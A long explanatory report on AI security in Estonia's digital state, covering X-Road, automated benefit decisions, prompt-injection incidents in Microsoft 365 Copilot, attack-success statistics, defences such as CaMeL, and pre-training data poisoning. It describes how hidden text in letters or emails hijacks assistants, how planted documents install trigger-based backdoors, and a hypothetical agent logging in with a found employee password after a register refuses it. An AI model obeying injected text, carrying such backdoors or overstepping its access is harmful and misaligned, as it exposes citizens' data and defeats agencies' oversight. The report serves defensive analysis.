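# Securing AI in digital states: national security and democratic resilience

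## What is a digital state, and what does securing its AI mean?

A digital state is one whose core functions, such as identity, registers, signatures and services, depend on connected digital systems. Most governments now have websites and databases, but in a digital state people normally deal with the government online, so much of the state's business stops when the computers do. Estonia, a Baltic country of about 1.3 million people, is the usual example. Estonians can vote, order prescriptions and apply for a marriage certificate from a laptop, as The Irish Times reported in *‘Will you e-marry me?’* (2026).

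Estonian agencies are now adding AI to these systems. An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. The term includes both the model and everything built around it. The harm an AI system can do depends largely on what it is connected to, so this section describes those connected systems first.

### Identity, registers and X-Road

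Estonians prove who they are online with an ID-card or a phone-based equivalent, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. The card's chip holds a secret cryptographic key. When the cardholder types a PIN to sign a document, the chip uses the key to compute a signature from the document's contents. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered even a single character of the document. Estonian administrative law has recognised digital signatures since August 2002, according to *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State’s Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023).

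Estonia keeps its records in many separate registers. Each authority runs its own computer systems, and a data exchange called X-Road has connected them since 2001, according to *X-Road* on e-Estonia, the government's showcase site. Under the "once-only" principle, people give the state a piece of information once, and agencies then fetch it from each other. Estonia also keeps the registers apart to avoid a common pool of data that could become a single point of failure, according to GovInsider's *Estonia's X-Road*.

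Before an agency joins X-Road, a certification authority verifies its identity and issues it certificates. The agency then runs a Security Server, a gateway between its own systems and the internet. When a program at agency A needs data that agency B holds, A's gateway signs the request, encrypts it and sends it straight to B's gateway. B must already have granted A access, because publishing a service on X-Road doesn't give anyone permission to use it. B's gateway signs the reply in the same way. Both gateways normally log the exchange, and a time-stamping service periodically certifies the logs, so that neither side can later deny what it sent. A central server keeps the list of members and the security policy, but the data never passes through it, and the gateways can keep working for a while if that server fails. X-Road's security architecture (2019) describes this design, and Interoperable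 Europe, a European Commission portal, describes it more briefly.

The National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, using figures from the Estonian authority that operates the exchange, reports that X-Road carried 374.9 million queries in July 2026 among 1,000 organisations, 251 of them government bodies. That averages about 140 queries a second. By the software company Nortal's count, about 67% of calls in the six months to May 2026 went from one government body to another.

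X-Road's guarantees have limits that matter once AI is involved. The exchange verifies organisations but leaves each agency to check which person or program behind the gateway is making a request. A signature proves only that a register sent an entry and that nobody changed it on the way, so X-Road will also deliver a false entry signed and time-stamped.

### One claim through the system

Under the rules Zolkin and colleagues described in 2023, a woman who has lost her job can apply for unemployment insurance benefit by logging in to the Unemployment Insurance Fund's website with her digital identity. The Fund's software then checks the employment register, which employers must keep up to date, to see whether she still has a job and why her last one ended, since the benefit is generally for people who did not leave by choice. It also checks a separate insurance database to see whether she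 has at least 12 months of insurance within the 36 months before she registered as unemployed.

If all these conditions are met, the software grants the benefit with no official involved; otherwise, it refuses. A refusal must include the reasons and explain how to contest it. The Fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023.

Some benefits don't require a claim. Under Estonia's *Family Benefits Act* (2016), in the version in force until September 2026, the Social Insurance Board checks the data it holds and notifies parents that they have a right to payment. ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits* and OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, both describe how an entry in the population register triggers the offer once parents have registered and named their child.

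Zolkin and colleagues defend the Fund's practice of deciding without first hearing the applicant. They argue that the decision rests strictly on register data, which nothing she said could change. This may well be right as law, but it also shows how much the system's security depends on the registers. If an employer enters the wrong reason for a dismissal, or an intruder edits the entry, the program automatically refuses the application even though it is working correctly.

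A claim like this also needs several systems to be running at the same time, and attackers can disrupt them, as they did in Estonia in 2007. In April of that year, the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers with junk traffic. Estonian officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attackers stole hardly any data, but they made services unreachable, and that was enough to make the uptime of a bank or a ministry a national security concern. NATO accredited a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the following year.

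Denial-of-service attacks like these are now routine. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) registered a record 756 in 2025, over a third more than the year before (*Cyber Security in Estonia*, 2026). Just under 100 of them, or roughly one in eight, affected a service, compared with nearly one in five in earlier years. So defences against the kind of attack used in 2007 have improved. But the year's most extensive outages worldwide came from technical failures at large cloud companies, not from attacks.

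### How much AI the state uses

The software that decides the benefit claim follows rules that people wrote, so it isn't AI in any interesting sense. The same Fund also runs a learning system, called OTT, which estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months and which factors matter most in her case. Officials use these estimates when they advise her. Both programs can process the same woman's case in the same week, but they raise quite different security problems.

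The best count of systems like OTT comes from the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). The ministry in charge of digital affairs kept a public list of more than 130 AI solutions, which Estonians call "kratts" after a creature of folklore. The auditors found that nobody had updated the list for two to three years. It included projects that agencies had since abandoned, and specialists doubted that many of the entries were AI at all.

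The auditors therefore ran their own survey. Of the 48 organisations that answered, 20 had built AI solutions, and just under 30 solutions were in active use. The audit office was not quite consistent, because elsewhere it counted about 30 solutions created, most of them still in testing. The survey did not cover every body on the ministry's list, so the gap between 30 and the 130 solutions listed does not show that the rest were unused. Still, clearly far fewer solutions were in use than advertised. Those in use included models that flag suspicious VAT refunds, software that looks for contraband in customs X-rays, and a system that checks from satellite images whether farmers have mown their fields.

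The most widely used home-grown tool was Bürokratt, a chatbot that RIA develops and that agencies can build into their own websites. It had cost more than six million euros and served ten public bodies, which is over 600,000 euros per body, though that figure falls as more agencies join. The quality of its answers depends heavily on how much work each agency puts into training it.

Foreign products were much more widely used. Of the 48 organisations, 35 used or had used ChatGPT, 17 Microsoft's Copilot, nine the writing assistant Grammarly and six Google's Gemini. Only seven said they used no foreign product. This reliance on foreign products is perhaps the most important finding for security, because the state neither built these tools nor runs them. They are part of its supply chain, meaning the outside data, models, software, chips and cloud services its systems depend on.

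The auditors finished their work in December 2024, a long time ago in this field. In November 2026 the ministry assessed the most popular AI applications and concluded that Estonian institutions, companies and residents should under no circumstances use three of them. It put the state's own Bürokratt on its yellow list, according to *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026), a report in the Estonian Russian-language business publication Деловые ведомости.

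Ukraine has added an AI assistant, Diia.AI, to its public-services portal, and Albania has given a virtual assistant named Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. In the United States, 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to a survey cited in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

### Three aims of security

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (no one tampers with systems), and availability (services stay usable). X-Road's designers built the data exchange around all three, and Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI.

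For an AI system, confidentiality covers the training data, what users type, what the model answers, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A tax chatbot breaches confidentiality if it reveals one person's debts to another, as does an official who pastes a claimant's medical file into a foreign chatbot whose operator has no right to see it.

Integrity, on Banerjee and Aarne's account, means that nobody has secretly or without authority modified the model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. In data poisoning, someone could add false records to the VAT model's training data so that it approves refund claims from a certain kind of firm. The tax office would then have lost the integrity of its model without losing any files. Prompt injection is harder to fit under this definition. An attacker plants text in what a language model reads, and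 the model follows it as an instruction. The model's weights don't change, but the citizen receives the attacker's answer. A public service has little use for a definition of integrity that this attack doesn't violate, so the term should also cover the system's outputs.

Availability fails if Bürokratt stops responding on the day people file their tax returns, whether because someone has flooded it with questions or because its data centre has lost power. Banerjee and Aarne think that the market already protects availability, since outages lose companies revenue and customers, but neglects integrity. They are probably right about integrity, but their argument about availability is less convincing for a state. A cloud company has an incentive to keep most customers online most of the time, and a small country's benefit office on payment day is one customer among thousands. Auväärt, who heads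 Estonia's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a related point in *Cybersecurity, trust and the resilience of Estonia's digital society*, where he takes the 2025 cloud failures as evidence of how heavily daily life depends on a few global providers.

An AI system can give wrong answers because of poor data, without any security failure. In the audit office's survey, 38 of 48 organisations rated the quality of their own data as only satisfactory or poor, and a model trained on such data will make mistakes. Poor data also affects security, because a few deliberate errors are harder to notice in records that are already full of accidental ones.

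### Target, tool and intruder

People use the phrase "AI attack" for situations that have little in common. In some, an attacker targets the state's AI by poisoning the VAT model, injecting instructions into a chatbot or taking it offline, and the defender must protect the AI system.

In other cases, AI is the attacker's tool, and the victim may not own any AI. A criminal who uses a language model to write a convincing message in Estonian and steal a pensioner's login is attacking a person and an identity system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies that indicate criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyber operations. Auväärt puts Estonia's fraud losses at 29 million euros in 2025 and names the disappearance of language barriers as one cause. Estonian has about a million speakers, and the language used to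 give some protection against foreign fraudsters. Nobody has shown how much of the 29 million is due to AI.

An AI agent may also intrude without anyone telling it to. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as opening files, calling databases or sending messages. For example, an agency might set one to clear a backlog of claims. If a register refuses it access, the agent might log in with an employee's password that it finds in a shared folder. No outsider has attacked anything, and nobody has tampered with the model. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless list misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue something their operators did not intend, as threat actors alongside hostile states, insiders and terrorists. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. The distinction matters little to the register's owner, but it matters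 a lot for preventing another intrusion, because there is no criminal to deter when an agent acts on its own.

Estonia has announced plans to give AI agents their own personal ID numbers, so that people can let an agent act on their behalf without handing over their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). A separate number could make it easier to see in a log that an agent acted, and to give the agent narrower rights than its owner has. It would not stop an agent from using a password it had found.

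The cases can also overlap. If an attacker injects instructions into an agency's agent and the agent then copies files out of a register, the agent is first the target and then the tool. It helps to ask who gave the instruction that caused the harm, which was the attacker here and nobody in the example of the backlog of claims.

Everyday terms fit these cases only roughly. "Manipulation" usually means that someone has made the state's AI behave as they want, which makes the AI the target. But people also speak of AI manipulating voters, and there it is a tool. "Misuse" also treats AI as a tool, one that does what its user asks for a harmful purpose. An agent that intrudes unasked fits neither word well. "Disruption" names an effect, the loss of a service, which any of the three cases can cause, so a promise to protect the country from "AI disruption" doesn't identify the threat. An attacker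 can overload a chatbot, or use AI to find a hole in an ordinary portal and crash it, and an agent can lock a database by accident.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to inspect

The Fund's benefit rule fits on one line. Let *m* be the months of insurance in the last 36:

grant the benefit if she is unemployed, and *m* ≥ 12, and she did not leave by choice.

An auditor can find this line in the program, compare it with the statute, and test it with *m* = 11 and *m* = 12. If someone has changed the 12 to a 2, the auditor can see the change. Zolkin and colleagues stress that when the steps are traceable, a court can judge whether a decision followed the law.

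A learning system has no such line. Bengio and colleagues describe how the models behind today's general-purpose AI come about. Data passes through layers of small connected units, and each connection has a strength, its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples. What comes out is a function

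output = *f*(*x*, *w*),

where *x* is the input and *w* is the list of weights, which in a large language model runs to billions of numbers. Every number in the list is open to inspection, but no single one of them means "refuse" or "twelve months". Whatever the model does is spread across the list.

Testers can instead feed the model inputs and watch what it does. This works well for behaviour that shows up often but badly for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Testers have cleverer methods, including searching the model's weights for suspicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne judge these still badly underdeveloped. They add that security tools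 can flag a change to ordinary code, while poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace.

People can miss flaws even in code they can read. RIA notes that over 48,000 software vulnerabilities came to light in 2025, most of them presumably in programs that people wrote and could have read. Once someone finds such a flaw, they can usually fix it at a specific place in the code and then check the fix. With a trained model, it may be unclear where the fault is or whether retraining has removed it.

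The trust services described above do not solve this problem either. An agency can compute a digital fingerprint of a model file and have the supplier sign it, much as X-Road gateways sign their messages. The agency can then check whether anyone has swapped or edited the file since it was signed. But if the model was poisoned during training, the fingerprint will still match, because the file was already poisoned when the supplier signed it.

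## How can someone manipulate a public AI service while it is running?

Anyone who can send a document to a public body can try to manipulate an AI system that reads it. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions for the model in an email, a web page or an uploaded file, and needs no password. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists prompt injection among eleven known types of attack on AI systems. It may be the hardest of them for public services to avoid, because much of their work is reading what strangers send in.

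### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one,

*P*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ),

then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Suppose an agency builds an assistant that summarises letters. The developer writes an instruction, the software adds the text of the letter after it, and the model receives both as a single sequence. The formula has no separate slot for commands. Every token enters the calculation in the same way, whoever wrote it.

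Developers put markers around text to show where it came from, and they train models to give the developers' instructions more weight than anything in a letter. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the text, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. A well-trained model will usually ignore a command in a letter, but nothing in its design prevents it from following one.

Databases once had a similar problem. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would run as a further command. Security specialists call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the person whose surname is ___", and then sends the surname separately. Because the command is already fixed,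 the database treats anything typed into the surname box as a surname, even if it is written as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that language models don't distinguish instructions from data. (The NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and keeps most of its staff's surnames secret, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.) Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers are all attempts to add this distinction. He therefore sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

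David C hedges this claim, limits it to current models and offers no proof. Someone may yet build a model that takes commands and data through separate channels, but there is reason to expect the problem to be hard to solve. A surname in a database query doesn't need to influence what the database does, but a summary of a letter is useless unless the letter influences it. A better model would have to let the letter affect the output in some ways and not in others, and no one has a precise rule for which ways to allow.

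David C prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that lets someone use its authority to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. A human equivalent would be a clerk with the keys to the archive who fetches whatever a note in his in-tray asks for. Programmers can make ordinary software check who is asking and what that person may do, but a language model can't do this reliably because the request and the material it is working on reach it mixed together. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers should assume an attacker will sometimes succeed, and decide what the model may access with that in mind. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a service, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

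### A letter to the benefits office

Suppose the Unemployment Insurance Fund has given its case officers an assistant built on a language model, and the woman from the earlier example, who is claiming unemployment benefit, uploads a letter from her former employer. The letter contains a passage that a person wouldn't notice on the page, but that the software extracts with the rest of the text. The employer or the woman herself might have written this passage for the assistant to read. How much damage it can do depends mostly on what the assistant has access to.

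If the assistant can only answer questions about the letter, the passage can make the answers false. An officer who asks why the job ended might read that the employer dismissed the employee, although according to the visible text she resigned. An officer who opens the letter or checks the employment register will catch this, but officers will open fewer letters once they have seen a few hundred accurate summaries.

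If the assistant can also read other files, such as earlier claims and medical certificates, the passage can make it fetch them and include their contents in the answer. An officer who is already allowed to see those files learns nothing improper. But if the Fund offered the same assistant to the public, the person who wrote the passage could use it to read a stranger's medical certificate.

If the assistant can change records or send messages, the attack can work without anyone reading or believing anything. The passage might make the assistant enter a false reason for the dismissal, or send a claimant's file to an outside address. X-Road would then deliver the false entry to every agency that requested it, and under the once-only principle those agencies wouldn't ask the woman. The logs would show an authorised change made by the Fund's own system.

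Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. This is a useful test for the risk of data theft, because removing any one of the three prevents the theft. It is less useful for a state's registers, because an assistant that can edit a register can do serious damage without sending any data out.

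### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 models, in 41 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a file, and used it to try to cause a particular harmful action. In one, the participant tried to make an agent checking someone's inbox mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

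Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that worked through tools (4.8%), the kind most like the benefits assistant, than against agents that wrote code (2.5%).

A success rate of 1% may sound tolerable, but an attacker can send more than one letter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

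1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one letter succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th letter. At a success rate of 0.5% per letter, the best rate in the contest, a hundred letters still give the attacker a 39% chance. Halving the success rate therefore helps the defender very little, since the attacker can send twice as many letters.

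Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attacks can succeed less often or more often than the average success rate suggests. Suppose attacks work 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine, for an average of 1%. A hundred attempts on a task picked at random would then succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because most tasks can't be broken at all. Something like this happened in the contest, where nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. But attackers also learn, and participants reused what had worked. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and the attacks that broke Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. For most models, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

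The contest made attacks easier in one respect, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas someone writing to a benefits office would have to guess. The models also date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Resistance to attack can therefore improve quickly between generations, although a 16% success rate is still worrying.

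Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues used methods that repeatedly revised the text of an attack to get past each defence, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

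The two papers count different things, which is why these figures seem hard to square with 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues report the share of individual attempts that succeed, including a novice's first try. Nasr and colleagues report the share of test cases in which a persistent attacker with a lot of computing power eventually succeeds. The contest results look much more like theirs when counted by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked: 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5, and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A state should use the rate per attempt to assess the risk from a claimant who tries once, and the share of cases in which an attack eventually succeeds to assess the risk from a foreign intelligence service.

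Estonia's digital identity system offers a little protection against the claimant. She logs in before uploading anything, so each doctored letter would be logged under her name. But anyone can email a case officer without logging in, and criminals can use stolen identities. David C also recommends logging what the model tries to do with its tools, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and the log may show their early failures. This works better against someone still refining an attack on the live service than against someone who has already practised on a copy of the assistant elsewhere.

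### Incidents in office assistants

The best-documented flaws in a product that governments use are in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft's Copilot was the second most widely used foreign AI product in the Estonian audit office's survey. Such an assistant has two parts of Willison's trifecta by design, because it reads its user's private files and it reads emails from anyone who has the user's address.

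In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak internal data. The attack worked if the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer, even if she had never opened the email or clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

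*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past all the defences it lists for Copilot at the time: a classifier trained to spot injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a rule about which websites the user's browser could contact. Copilot could not send an email by itself, but data could leave through the ordinary software that displayed its answers. An agency that asks only whether an assistant has a "send" function may therefore miss this route.

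More flaws followed in 2026. In June the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, which needed one click from the victim and exposed emails, meeting details and the one-time codes that people use to log in, according to Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026). According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Varonis called the flaw critical, Microsoft scored it 6.5, partly because of that click, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that no user action was needed. In August TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, another chain of flaws reported by Varonis, which Microsoft has also patched.

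ChatMate, also from August, is the case closest to the letter in the benefits office. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker who wrote it could connect live to the conversation, send further prompts and read the replies. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess everything in advance, which makes the contest's artificial conditions less reassuring.

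On 3 December 2026, Simonovich published *ReLeak* (2026), which describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers at Cato Networks know of no real victims, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

These reports show that the attacks were possible, not that anyone has used them to steal from a ministry, and most come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. But victims are unlikely to report an attack that leaves no trace in the assistant's answer. Zero-click leaks were still appearing eighteen months after EchoLeak in a flagship product of one of the world's richest companies, which is roughly what one would expect from David C's argument.

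Governments are meanwhile putting more data through such tools. Smith (2026) reported in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* that Massachusetts officials say residents' data is safe with the state's AI assistant, but privacy advocates are not convinced.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, which clearly helps. In the contest, attacks worked several times more often on some models than on others of similar general ability, a difference Dziemian and colleagues attribute mainly to how each company trains its models. However, *PromptArmor* (2025) leaves out defences such as SecAlign, which retrain the model to resist injection, on the grounds that they make it worse at following legitimate instructions even when nobody is attacking. This trade-off does not seem inevitable, since the most capable of the three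 Claude models in the contest was also the hardest to manipulate. So far, training has not reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero.

A filter is a separate program that inspects incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack. David C warns against filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Filters that use a trained model do better, but they often block legitimate work too. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one called PIGuard on an agent that ran on a small older model, GPT-4o-mini. On tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 41% of the time without the filter and never with it. New attacks that *AutoDojo* generated succeeded 43% of the time without the filter and 12% with it. With no attack under way, the filter reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 65% to 30%. It caused no such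 drop on shopping tasks, so the effect depends heavily on the kind of work.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for a different filter and a larger model, GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 61% of its tasks without the filter and 32% with it. The tests ran on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks. Some tasks were impossible because the planted text had overwritten information the agent needed, which lowers both figures but doesn't explain the gap between them.

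Losses of this size would be worse in a benefits office than in a shop. Letters to the state are full of requests to the reader, such as "please reconsider my claim" and "kindly forward this to the doctor". A filter strict enough to stop most attacks will probably block some of these letters too, and the claimant will not know why her letter had no effect.

Developers can also mark outside text as data, or repeat the real instruction after it. Both take little effort, and David C thinks that marking can make attacks harder. However, Nasr and colleagues found that two such methods let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. Tests that use only a fixed list can therefore overstate how well these methods work.

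### Limits on what the assistant can do

The model will sometimes follow the wrong text, so the remaining defences are meant to limit the harm this does. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises letters does not need permission to edit registers. David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model reads text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's rights. While reading the claimant's letter, the assistant could open her file and add a document to it, because she could do that herself, but it could not open her neighbour's file.

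The rule is attractive because it does not depend on detecting anything. According to The Record, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". That seems right for an office assistant, as most of its value comes from combining a stranger's email with the user's private files. The rule would limit an agent handling benefits claims much less, because each claim involves only one person's file anyway.

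The next safeguard is human approval, where the assistant proposes an action and an official confirms it. Its value depends on what the official sees. Dziemian and colleagues stress that a manipulated agent can report that all went well, and that the full record of what it did is usually too long for anyone to check. If the official reads the assistant's own description of the action, she is relying on text the attacker may have influenced. Ordinary software should therefore generate the approval screen from the action itself, for example "change reason for dismissal from *resigned* to *dismissed*, file 4417". But an official who approves several hundred of these a day will stop reading them carefully, so it makes sense to save approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

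The most ambitious defence keeps untrusted text away from decisions altogether. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose an officer asks CaMeL to copy the job's end date from the letter into the claim.

1. The first model sees the officer's request but never the letter. It writes a short plan: open the letter, find the date, write the date into the claim.
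2. The second model reads the letter and returns the date. It has no tools, so it can't open, change or send anything.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and before every action it checks rules that people have written, such as one against sending claim data outside the agency.

If the letter contains a hidden command to send the file elsewhere, the second model may well follow it, but it can only return a wrong answer in place of the date. It can't send the file, because the plan was complete before anyone opened the letter and doesn't include that step. In this way, CaMeL protects the agent's actions much as parameterised queries protect database commands.

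CaMeL moderately reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, against 84% for an agent without defences. This is a smaller loss than that from the filters that halved the number of completed tasks, although the experiments used different models and are only roughly comparable. *CARI* (2026) lists several related systems, including some that label data by origin and others that run untrusted extensions in isolation.

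CaMeL leaves two gaps. The second model can still return a false date, and a plausible one will go into the claim unless someone checks it against a register. The design also needs a plan that doesn't depend on what the letter says, such as "copy the date". A request like "read this letter and do whatever it requires" doesn't provide one, yet many people want an assistant for that kind of request.

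The NCSC's pessimism and the case for better design are therefore less opposed than they seem. David C's argument is about the model, and he recommends conventional safeguards that restrict what the whole system can do. For a decision like the unemployment benefit, such safeguards can contain most of the danger. Ordinary software already applies the rule for granting the benefit, using register data. A language model could read the letter and pick a reason for dismissal from a fixed list, the software could compare that reason with the register, and an officer could look at any mismatch. The most the hidden passage could then do is waste an officer's time, because the model's output could not trigger a payment.

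The safeguards are also software and can fail. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's documented block on outgoing traffic failed. But engineers can usually find and repair the fault in an ordinary control like this, and no one can promise the same for a model's learned tendencies.

An agency that buys an office assistant can't rebuild it along these lines and can only change its settings. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Blocking Copilot from reading outside email protects a case officer from instructions hidden in those messages, but she then has to read claimants' emails without its help.

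## How can an AI system be poisoned before the state uses it?

In data poisoning, an attacker can plant false or malicious material in a model's training data years before a ministry buys the model. Prompt injection, by contrast, works on a service that is already running. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put text into public code repositories that anyone could write to. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the planted text let users get past the model's safety rules.

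An attacker can poison an AI system through the text used for pre-training, the examples used for fine-tuning, the finished model file and its software, or the documents that a service looks up when it answers. These routes differ a lot in the access an attacker needs and in how much the state can check.

### Pre-training data

Developers pre-train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it copied from the public web. To poison a model, an attacker only has to publish text that the developer will collect. Researchers used to measure the poison as a share of the training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical, since even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

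*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and the larger ones were given proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed.

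The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

of its training data. This is 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. If the clean documents were equally long, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of the poisoned ones.

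Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. Gibberish is also fairly harmless and easy to notice. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtle, such as favouring certain applicants, or that a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. In a separate test, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

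Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive later training. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned data trained the models to download and run an attacker's program when they met a trigger. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send anything once the agent was in use.

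When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts that contained the trigger path. A prompt was included in that figure if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned models almost never issued it without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The smaller models were less vulnerable, at 51.9% and 13.1%. This difference is worrying because commercial models are much larger than any of those tested.

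However, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, which held roughly as many tokens as the 250 in the earlier study, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts per prompt. They ran this test once with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters. A better attack might do more with the same amount of text. Still, the figure of 250 documents should not be treated as the number needed to take over a government's AI agent.

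A state that buys a commercial model can inspect almost none of this. Estonian agencies that use ChatGPT can't read the text that OpenAI trained it on.

### Fine-tuning data

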